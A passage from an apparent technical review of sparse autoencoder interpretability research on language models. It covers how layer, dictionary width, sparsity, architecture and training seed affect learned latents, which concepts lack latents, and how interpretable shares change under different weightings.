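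The result for concepts is stronger, since 74.7% is about twice the figure for all tokens and the group is larger, with around 38 latents. But many of these concepts are sets of related words. One latent labeled as enforcing or imposing rules fires on "impose", "imposes", "imposition" and "enforce", almost always at layer 3. A "comparative relations" latent in the discourse group fires on "than", "above", "compared" and "over". A model can detect such words in early layers because doing so doesn't require the meaning of the passage. Some of these latents might not count as concepts under the stricter rule that Wang and colleagues used to separate concepts from surface patterns.

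The design also selects the layer where a change would most affect the next prediction, whereas the usual approach of training a dictionary on one layer shows what that layer contains. A word's identity might be present in every layer but matter most near the end. The candidate layers also excluded layers 0 to 2, where the simplest latents are usually expected, and the last four layers. Zeng and colleagues don't interpret their table as evidence against the usual view of what layers encode on average, and these differences in design support that caution.

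### Whether interpretability changes with depth

Paulo and colleagues found that autointerpretation scores were lower in the earliest layers and then roughly constant through the rest of the model. One would expect the opposite if latents near the input were mostly simple word detectors, since those should be the easiest to explain. One possible reason is that many early latents fire on an odd assortment of tokens that no short description covers, which would also fit the small share of layer 0 latents that detect one word. The scores are averages, so they don't give the share of latents that are interpretable at any layer.

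Zeng and colleagues trained a separate dictionary of 16,384 latents on each of the model's 16 layers. They call 2,675 to 3,135 latents per layer interpretable, or 16% to 19%, with little trend across layers. But they count a latent as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 and it has at least four activating contexts. No person or model judged whether those contexts had anything in common, so the flat trend reflects how strongly latents fire.

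### What a middle-layer report can show

If Claude resembles Gemma, the middle layer that Templeton and colleagues studied may be near the layer where latents tied to particular words are rarest. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the second detector found 53 single-token latents at layer 21, compared with 157 at layer 4 and 141 at the last layer. An audit of the middle layer alone would describe that layer accurately but understate the share of word-related latents across all the model's dictionaries.

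A report on a middle layer also can't show where the model first computed a property. Balcells and colleagues traced near copies of GPT-2 small's layer 5 latent for panic back to layer 0, but someone who had only the layer 5 dictionary could think the latent took five layers of processing to compute. To measure how the share of abstract latents changes with depth, researchers would need to apply the same rule to random latents from every layer. The census rule would suit this, but Wang and colleagues applied it only to layer 21 of one model.

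## How dictionary width, sparsity, architecture and training seed change the results

A dictionary's width, sparsity, architecture and random starting weights can each change which latents it learns, even when the model and the text stay the same. Several teams have measured how these settings affect interpretability scores. Their effect on the share of abstract latents is much less clear, because the census by Wang and colleagues used one width and one sparsity budget.

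### Width

Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their Claude dictionary with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. This is feature splitting, and the more specific latents have directions close to the original's. Wider dictionaries can also contain latents that don't come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest one seemed related.

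The San Francisco group grew about as fast as the dictionary did. The largest dictionary had about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest, so a random sample from either would include a San Francisco latent about equally often. If every subject split at this rate, a wider dictionary would cover the same mix of subjects with more specific latents. But the researchers chose to describe this one group, and other subjects may split faster or slower.

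*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared widths more systematically, running eight tests of dictionary quality on more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, autointerpretation scores and reconstruction quality generally rose. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design. Latents in wider dictionaries were therefore easier to describe, but the general ones missed more of the cases they seemed to cover. Both results fit with splitting, since it is easier to say exactly when a latent for Alcatraz fires than when one for San Francisco does. However, all the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of text, so the widest ones may have been less fully trained.

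Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, traces splitting to the training objective itself. The theory covers dictionaries that minimize squared error plus a penalty on the activations, and it gives conditions that any pair of latents must meet at an optimum. Take a latent $p$ for San Francisco and a latent $c$ for its cable cars, with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$ and an angle $\theta$ between their directions. If $\bar z_c$ is the average activation of $c$, and $c$ is silent on at least some tokens, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

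$$\frac{z_c-\bar z_c}{\bar z_c}$$

on the tokens where $p$ is silent. If $c$ only ever fires when $p$ does, then $z_c$ is zero on all of those tokens and the expression always equals −1. So $\cos\theta$ has to be 1, which means that the two latents have the same direction. Two latents with different directions can't have this relationship at an optimum. The dictionary has to break up the San Francisco latent or silence it on cable cars, even if the model itself represents both the city and the cable cars. Dorrell also shows that in the limit of an unrealistically wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own latent.

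Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, with no more than $K$ of them present on any input. They predict that if a dictionary's sparsity suits $K$, a narrow dictionary should learn the most common features, and a wider one should keep those and add rarer ones. A general latent that disappears through splitting should therefore come back in a wide enough dictionary, alongside the more specific latent.

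Peng and colleagues studied dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger one. They also followed three hierarchies, for prefixes, geography and species. Dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best at recovering every level. Some general latents disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones.

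Dorrell's theory penalizes every additional active latent, while Peng and colleagues' theory only caps the number of active latents, so a general and a specific latent can both fire without penalty if they fit under the cap. This difference could explain part of the conflict. Language models that predict text token by token may also behave differently from embedding models.

Even if broad latents survive, they don't determine what a typical latent in a wide dictionary is like. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of other latents. Suppose 17% of the small dictionary's latents were abstract, all of them survived, and every added latent was narrow. The abstract share would fall to about 0.5%. If the added latents were abstract as often as the old ones, the share would stay at 17%. The increase in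 autointerpretation scores doesn't distinguish these cases, because narrow latents are easy to explain.

### Sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that each dictionary has a correct L0 (number of active latents), and that a dictionary with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents make a decomposition easier to read but less accurate.

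Suppose a model represents "legal text" and "Latin phrase" as two directions at right angles, each with length 1 when present, and the two often occur together. A dictionary has one latent for each but can use only one latent per token. Its Latin latent could point purely toward Latin or in a mixed direction of 0.8 Latin and 0.6 legal text.

| Present on the token | Tokens, of 100 | Squared error per token, pure latent | Squared error per token, mixed latent |
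|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text only | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin only | 10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | 20 | 4.4 |

On Latin tokens in legal text, the pure latent captures only one of the two directions. The mixed latent activates at 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and captures nearly everything, so training will favor it. If two latents could fire on the same token, the pair of pure latents would have no error. The mixed latent fires more strongly on Latin in legal text (1.4) than on Latin elsewhere (0.8), so anyone who read its top passages would conclude that the model has a feature for legal Latin.

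Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that training a dictionary with too low an L0 can make its latents mix correlated features. They made artificial activations from five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started a second dictionary at the correct answer but gave it an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative amount of it instead. They suggest that in a real model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

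In a larger example with 50 features, 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, one dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct one here.

Setting L0 too low or too high mixed features, but too low an L0 affected every latent, while too high an L0 left many correct. When L0 was moved to the correct value during training, dictionaries that had started too high learned the correct features, but those that had started too low kept many incorrect latents.

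Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested how well small groups of latents could identify known concepts in over 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. Below that L0, the latents' directions also began to overlap much more, as they did in the artificial examples. Many public dictionaries on Neuronpedia, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100, which would make mixed latents common in the dictionaries people browse.

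An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that their overlap measure sometimes stays near its minimum over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. They also suspect that no single L0 suits a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a different L0, 50 to 150, as a compromise across their tests. They found that a lower L0 often helped autointerpretation. The two results are compatible if the tests measure different things. The classification tasks start from a known concept and check whether a few latents identify it, whereas autointerpretation starts from a latent, and one for legal Latin might pass easily. A dictionary with too low an L0 could therefore score well on interpretability and still contain few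 latents that match the model's own features.

None of these experiments counted abstract latents, but a tight budget also encourages token-in-context latents, so a low L0 may add to their number.

### Architecture

The main designs differ in how they limit the number of active latents:

| Design | How it limits active latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Adds a cost in proportion to the activations, which also makes the surviving activations smaller |
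| Gated | Decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly |
| TopK | Keeps the K largest activations on each token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of K per token across a batch, so some tokens get more than others |
| JumpReLU | Sets an activation to zero if it is below that latent's own threshold |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest |

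In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the first group of latents must reconstruct the input without the later groups, so training favors keeping general latents that a flat dictionary would split or absorb. This design can be combined with other sparse autoencoder architectures, and SAEBench uses a version with BatchTopK.

Human raters found Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B similarly interpretable. SAEBench's tests showed clearer differences between designs. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and ReLU the worst, but most of the differences shrank at higher L0. Matryoshka reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK, but when L0 was between 40 and 200 it had the best results on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing (identifying a known concept from a few latents), and three tests of whether researchers can change or delete one concept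 without affecting others. One of those three, spurious correlation removal, deletes a few latents to remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier for professions. Matryoshka was the only design that generally improved with width on this test.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on part of this ranking. Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed of the test. Most scores barely changed. Autointerpretation averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two dictionaries scored once each would need to differ by about 0.016 for the gap to mean much. But targeted probe perturbation, another of the three tests that delete or change concepts, averaged 0.094 with 50 latents deleted, and its standard deviation was 0.021.

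Chanin then scored dictionaries throughout their training. With 500 latents deleted, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes dictionaries worse. He concludes that researchers shouldn't use either test. Without them, Matryoshka loses two of its five wins and the evidence that it improves with width on spurious correlation removal. Its lead on absorption is unaffected because Chanin did not audit that test. RAVEL, the remaining test of changing one concept at a time, gave stable scores on one of its main measures.

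Even the better tests are unreliable for small differences. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Many papers compare variants this similar, often with one run of each, so many of the small improvements they report may be due to the seed.

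The audit could not establish whether autointerpretation tracks the quality of a dictionary, because Chanin checked the other tests on artificial activations with features he had chosen in advance, and these have no text for a language model to explain. The stable score of 0.839 is repeatable but may not be accurate.

Matryoshka dictionaries also don't eliminate token-level latents. Bhalla and colleagues used one to make maps in which tokens clustered by part of speech, with little sign of the subject matter. Keeping a general latent intact helps it cover its concept, but that concept can still be "noun" or "starts with S".

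When a design fixes the number of latents that can fire per token, other words in the sentence can also stop a latent from firing on its own concept. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, note that in a TopK dictionary, a latent can only start firing if another one stops. If someone changes "shovel" to "yellow shovel", a latent for yellow may replace one for shovels, although the shovel is still there. They tested 200 nouns by adding up to five adjectives one at a time, and found that the set of latents active on the noun changed much more than people's idea of the object would.

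### Random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose examined the seed's effect by training two TopK dictionaries that differed only in seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

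The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to match the latents in the two dictionaries. They paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with only 30% in dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

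The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more training seeds were compared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap between seeds was lower in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and higher after longer training. ReLU and Gated dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, and for ReLU this held at the same level of sparsity.

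Paulo and Belrose then had a language model explain every latent from two of the smaller dictionaries and scored the explanations by detection. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the latents below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Latents that appeared in more seeds tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one dictionary also scored high. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters embedded in longer words. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a latent would reappear.

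In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2 to see which kinds of latents recur. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, but the dictionaries were narrower, the model was different, and a match only required similar decoder directions.

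Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between, a pattern the average does not show. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which they fire | 0.44% | 0.18% |
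| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, capitalization or punctuation. Stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of words with related meanings, although some fired on a single word. GPT-5 could tell from the explanation alone whether a latent was stable with 0.88 accuracy. A language model wrote the labels, which can make a latent sound more abstract than it is, but labeling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the pattern holds for larger models, a dictionary's token-level latents depend on the seed more often than its abstract ones.

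An unstable latent can still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. Suppose part of the model's activity varies within a plane. One run might learn three latents with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active latents. The closest directions from the two runs are 60° apart, so their similarity is 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.7 the runs would share no latents. The three concepts that someone might read off the first run would have no counterparts in the second, even though both runs cover the same plane.

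Sparsity affects stability as well. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose along an S-shaped curve during training when 64 or 128 latents were active per token, but stayed near zero with 256. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that more active latents mean less overlap, and it suggests a drawback to raising L0 to the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favor. Stable features can still be wrong, because several runs could make the same mistake if the objective rewards it, as it does for legal Latin. However, latents can't all match the model's own features if each run finds different ones.

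Changing the training text is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five collections of text and found that pairs of them shared 26% to 59% of their latents. They emphasize that this overlap is high, since principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, mostly produced no shared directions. The remaining 41% to 74% of a dictionary's latents may depend on the choice of text.

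Similar latents in two dictionaries are weaker evidence that the model itself has similar features when both dictionaries started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope. Matches between latents from different layers may therefore result partly from the shared starting weights, and ruling this out would require dictionaries trained with independent seeds.

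### What seed dependence means for a showcased latent

If a report shows 40 latents and each has a 75% chance of reappearing in a second run, about 30 will reappear. At 30%, only about 12 will. Showcased latents probably do better than these averages, because researchers tend to choose latents with clear explanations and meanings beyond a single word fragment, and such latents recur more often. The four that Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 had close matches even in a dictionary for a second model. But in the Claude dictionaries, the single San Francisco latent of the smallest dictionary was replaced by narrower ones in later runs. Those runs also differed in width, so they can't show the effect of the seed alone.

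If a second training run produced no Golden Gate Bridge latent, the first run's latent would still fire on the bridge, and steering with it would still make Claude identify as the bridge. But the researchers would have less reason to say that the model itself represents the bridge as one unit. The second dictionary might instead combine latents for San Francisco, suspension bridges and landmarks, and reconstruct the model's activity just as well. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

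If most latents reappear either nearly always or almost never, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, one additional training run nearly settles which group a showcased latent belongs to. For a dictionary with 34 million latents, even one additional run takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics from a single run to predict whether a latent is stable, which takes less compute but is less certain. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

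## Which concepts have no latent of their own

To find out what a dictionary lacks, researchers have to start from a concept the model has learned and look for its latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found that a dictionary was much more likely to have a latent for a concept that came up often in text.

### Looking up a concept

The test had three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
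2. They took the five latents with the highest activations and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of each.
3. A person read the explanations and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent.

An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while one about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

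Wider dictionaries had latents for more concepts, but even the one with 34 million latents missed some. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The 60% could be too low, because a borough's latent might have ranked sixth or the model might have explained it badly. It could also be too high. The rater judged explanations, so a latent could pass because its explanation made it look like a better match than it was. The rule also accepted latents for only part of a concept, and a latent that passed might still miss most mentions of its borough.

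### How common a concept has to be

To see which concepts were missing, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with a single-word, mostly unambiguous name and counted how often each word appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The counts had some errors. For example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

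Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those it rarely mentioned did not. The frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have one was about the same in all four categories. In each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

| Latents in the dictionary | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|
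| 1,048,576 | About 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | About 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | About 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. So the number of alive latents roughly predicts which concepts a dictionary will include.

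By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion alive latents before it was likely to have one for a village mentioned once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary has. If 65% of the new dictionary's latents were dead, as in the Claude dictionary, its width would have to be about 2.9 billion. The training text would probably have to grow too, and in proportion to the number of latents if learning a concept takes a fixed number of occurrences, as the researchers assume.

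They suggest, tentatively, that the pattern is connected to Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in ordinary language. Under this law, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the tenth is a tenth as frequent, and so on:

$$p_r \approx \frac{c}{r}$$

Here $p_r$ is the frequency of the item with rank $r$, and $c$ is a constant. If a dictionary with $N$ alive latents learned the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency of $c/N$, so doubling the number of alive latents would halve the threshold. The Claude results seem to require $c$ to be close to 1, which Zipf's law doesn't explain.

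The law also implies that most concepts are rare. If $N$ concepts are more frequent than the threshold, another $9N$ have frequencies within a factor of ten below it. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimate that finding the features in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

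### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how the training objective could produce this order. In their simplest model, each feature is either present or absent. A present feature costs 1 if it has no latent, because the dictionary fails to reconstruct it, and a smaller sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for a feature with frequency $p_i$ therefore lowers the average loss by

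$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a latent for a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 lowers the loss by 0.0009, and a latent for a feature that is active on one token in a million lowers it by a thousandth as much. A dictionary with $N$ latents therefore minimizes the loss by covering the $N$ most common features.

This may also help explain why a dictionary can have a hundred latents for "the" and none for a London borough. Suppose "the" makes up 4% of tokens and a hundred latents divide it equally among different contexts. Each would fire on one token in 2,500, almost 5,000 times as often as a concept near the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary. Even a small gain on such common tokens can improve the training objective more than a new latent for a rare place would.

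Michaud and colleagues worried about a more extreme version, in which a feature varies continuously, for example around a circle. In their experiments, a dictionary could keep lowering its loss by giving each small arc of the circle its own latent. When they simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature behaved this way, the dictionary covered just 3 million features.

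Suppose the frequency of the $r$-th most common feature falls as $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a continuous feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it. Latents then pile up on continuous features only if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, which cannot happen under exact Zipf's law, where $\alpha$ is zero. Nobody knows either value for a real model. In artificial tests where a continuous feature also varied in strength, the dictionaries soon stopped benefiting from extra latents. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether latents pile up this way in real dictionaries.

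Other evidence supports the simpler claim that rare features are harder to learn. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, in which dictionaries recovered frequent features better than rare ones. *SynthSAEBench* also describes very rare features as difficult to learn and very frequent ones as dominating the reconstruction loss. In real dictionaries, according to *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the firing frequencies of learned latents tend toward a Zipf distribution, but the frequencies of the model's concepts may be distributed differently.

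Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept must be common in Claude's training data or in the dictionary's to get a latent, because the two datasets were very similar. Training dictionaries on specialized text helps separate the two, because it changes the dictionary's data but not the model's. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) does this with clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. Its dictionaries had a smaller reconstruction error than Google's general-purpose ones, and that error contained less structure that a dictionary could in principle learn. This suggests that some concepts lack a latent because they were rare in the dictionary's training data.

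### Information without a latent

A reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can identify a concept together. In their example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would be enough to specify New York City. Twenty latents, ten for regions and ten for kinds of place, could distinguish 100 places if each region had one place of each kind.

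The dictionary may therefore represent a missing borough through a combination of latents, such as one for London boroughs and another for southeast London. Someone searching the labels for that borough would still find nothing, and no single latent would be specific enough to detect or steer the concept. The test cannot distinguish this case from one in which the dictionary failed to capture the borough at all.

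A coverage test also needs a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses AlphaEarth embeddings, which are vectors describing places on the Earth's surface, and counts a class as covered if at least one latent separates it from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.60. A trained dictionary covered 140 of 159 classes, but an untrained random dictionary of the same size covered 120, and the entries of the original vectors covered 151. At a threshold of 0.65, the trained dictionary covered 116 classes and the random one covered 88, which widened the trained dictionary's lead from 20 classes to 28.

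Requiring a written explanation that names the concept is a much stricter test than requiring an AUROC of 0.60, so a random dictionary would probably do far worse on London boroughs. Running a random dictionary through the same procedure would show how much of the 60% depends on training.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Some information may be in none of the latents and remain in the reconstruction error, which many researchers call "dark matter". Shi and colleagues warn that papers use this name for several quantities that are not comparable.

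Bricken and colleagues measured the error by its effect on predictions. They replaced the activations of their model's MLP layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and recorded the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They compared it with the loss of the intact model and the loss with the MLP layer set to zero:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{dictionary}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}$$

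The main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss increase caused by setting the layer to zero. For example, the share would be 79% if the loss were 5.00 with the layer set to zero, 4.21 with the dictionary and 4.00 for the intact model. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%. The researchers expect a long tail of features, so that each further gain requires more latents than the last.

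The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, but the steering demonstrations also used the unexplained part. Templeton and colleagues changed the reconstruction by forcing a latent to a chosen value, then added the original error back. Claude was therefore still using whatever information the dictionary had failed to capture when it identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

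In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated what the error contains, using open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation vector. If a dictionary has no latent for Croydon, the model's Croydon direction should be left in the error whenever Croydon comes up. A regression can pick up such omissions if they are regular enough, but it could not predict the error if the error were random noise.

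The regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained. The gaps persisted as dictionaries grew, because small and large dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that their regression could not predict. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active latents fixed, this part stayed about the same size as dictionaries got wider, while the linear part shrank. They infer that features that do not yet have their own latent are mostly in the linear part, and that greater width alone may never remove the nonlinear part. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat with width.

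To check that the two parts differ, they trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on autointerpretation. These gaps are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part may contain some ordinary features too. Both parts affected the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

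The researchers kept the dictionary's directions but improved the encoding by searching more carefully for the best combination on each token. This reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. Some of the nonlinear error may come from structure that doesn't suit a sparse list of directions. For example, Shi and colleagues mention a model that represents character counts along a curve.

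### Why none of the percentages measures understanding

Variance explained can be high just because one part of the activity is easy to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the dictionaries reconstruct almost perfectly. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share of everything else is approximately

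$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}$$

The paper's figures imply that a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance ($w_1$). Outside that direction, the dictionaries left 33.0% of the variance unexplained, about 890 times the overall unexplained share. The variance explained, 65% for Claude and 99.96% for Qwen, therefore doesn't establish which model's dictionary captures more of its concepts.

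The loss measure can also be high when a dictionary's latents are hard to interpret. The 512 MLP neurons in the 2023 model never have negative activations, so a dictionary of 512 latents could copy them exactly. It would recover 100% of the loss reduction and explain 100% of the variance, yet the median neuron scored 0 in the interpretability audit. The sparsity penalty discourages this copying, but a weaker penalty allows something closer to it. The rise from 79% to 94.5% came partly from weakening the penalty.

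| Figure | What it measures | What could raise it without more understanding |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | London boroughs with a latent that passed the rater's test | Choosing places that people write about more often |
| 79% and 94.5% | Loss reduction recovered in a one-layer model | Latents that nobody can interpret |
| At least 65% | Variance explained at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | One large direction that is easy to reconstruct |

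Bricken and colleagues write that the question they are "least able to answer" is how much of the MLP layer their features explain. They suggest getting closer to an answer by replacing each latent's activation with the value a language model predicts from the latent's written explanation, then measuring how well the original model still performs. Bad explanations would lower the score. The paper estimated that, at 2023 prices, doing this for 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000, so a test on 1,000 such texts would have cost at least $12.5 million.

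## Weighting latents by firing frequency, variance explained and causal effect

The audits of random samples described earlier weighted every latent equally, so a latent that fired on half of all tokens counted as much as one that fired once in a million. Equal weights suit a description of the dictionary as a list, but on ordinary text a few latents fire constantly and most rarely fire. Weighting each latent by how often it fires, the variance it explains or its effect on the model can produce very different percentages from the same judgments.

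### Several shares from one set of judgments

Let $I_i$ be 1 if a judge finds latent $i$ interpretable and 0 if not. Every version of the interpretable share then has the same form:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,I_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ can be:

- 1 for every latent, which gives the unweighted share;
- the firing rate $p_i$, which is the share of tokens on which the latent fires;
- the variance explained $v_i$, which is how much the reconstruction error grows when researchers hold the latent at its average activation;
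- the causal effect $c_i$, which is how much some measure $m$ of the model's output changes, on average, when researchers ablate the latent.

In symbols, the last two are

$$v_i = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{(i)}\|_2^2-\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad c_i=\mathbb{E}\,\big|m(\mathbf{x})-m(\mathbf{x}_{(i)})\big|$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{(i)}$ is the reconstruction with latent $i$ at its average and $\mathbf{x}_{(i)}$ is the activation vector without latent $i$'s contribution.

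Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,980 each fire on 0.4% of tokens, and 70% of them are interpretable. The other 20 each fire on 50% of tokens, and none of them is interpretable. The unweighted share is 6,986 out of 10,000, or about 70%. On an average token, about 39.9 of the sparse latents and 10 of the dense ones are active, so the share weighted by firing rate is

$$\frac{0.7\times 39.92}{39.92+10} \approx 56\%$$

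Just 0.2% of the latents lower the share by 14 percentage points. The 56% is the probability that a randomly chosen firing comes from an interpretable latent.

The share weighted by variance also depends on how strongly the latents fire. Suppose the sparse latents have an activation of 6 whenever they fire and the dense ones 12, the reconstruction is exact, and all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The variance explained by a latent is then the variance of its activation, which is 0.143 for a sparse latent and 36 for a dense one. The interpretable share is 47%, but it would be 62% if the dense latents also fired at 6.

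Setting each latent to zero instead of its average gives a share of 35%. The difference matters most for dense latents. A latent that fires at exactly 12 on every token adds the same vector everywhere, so the decoder's offset could replace it. It explains no variance, but deleting it without adjusting the offset would make the reconstruction much worse.

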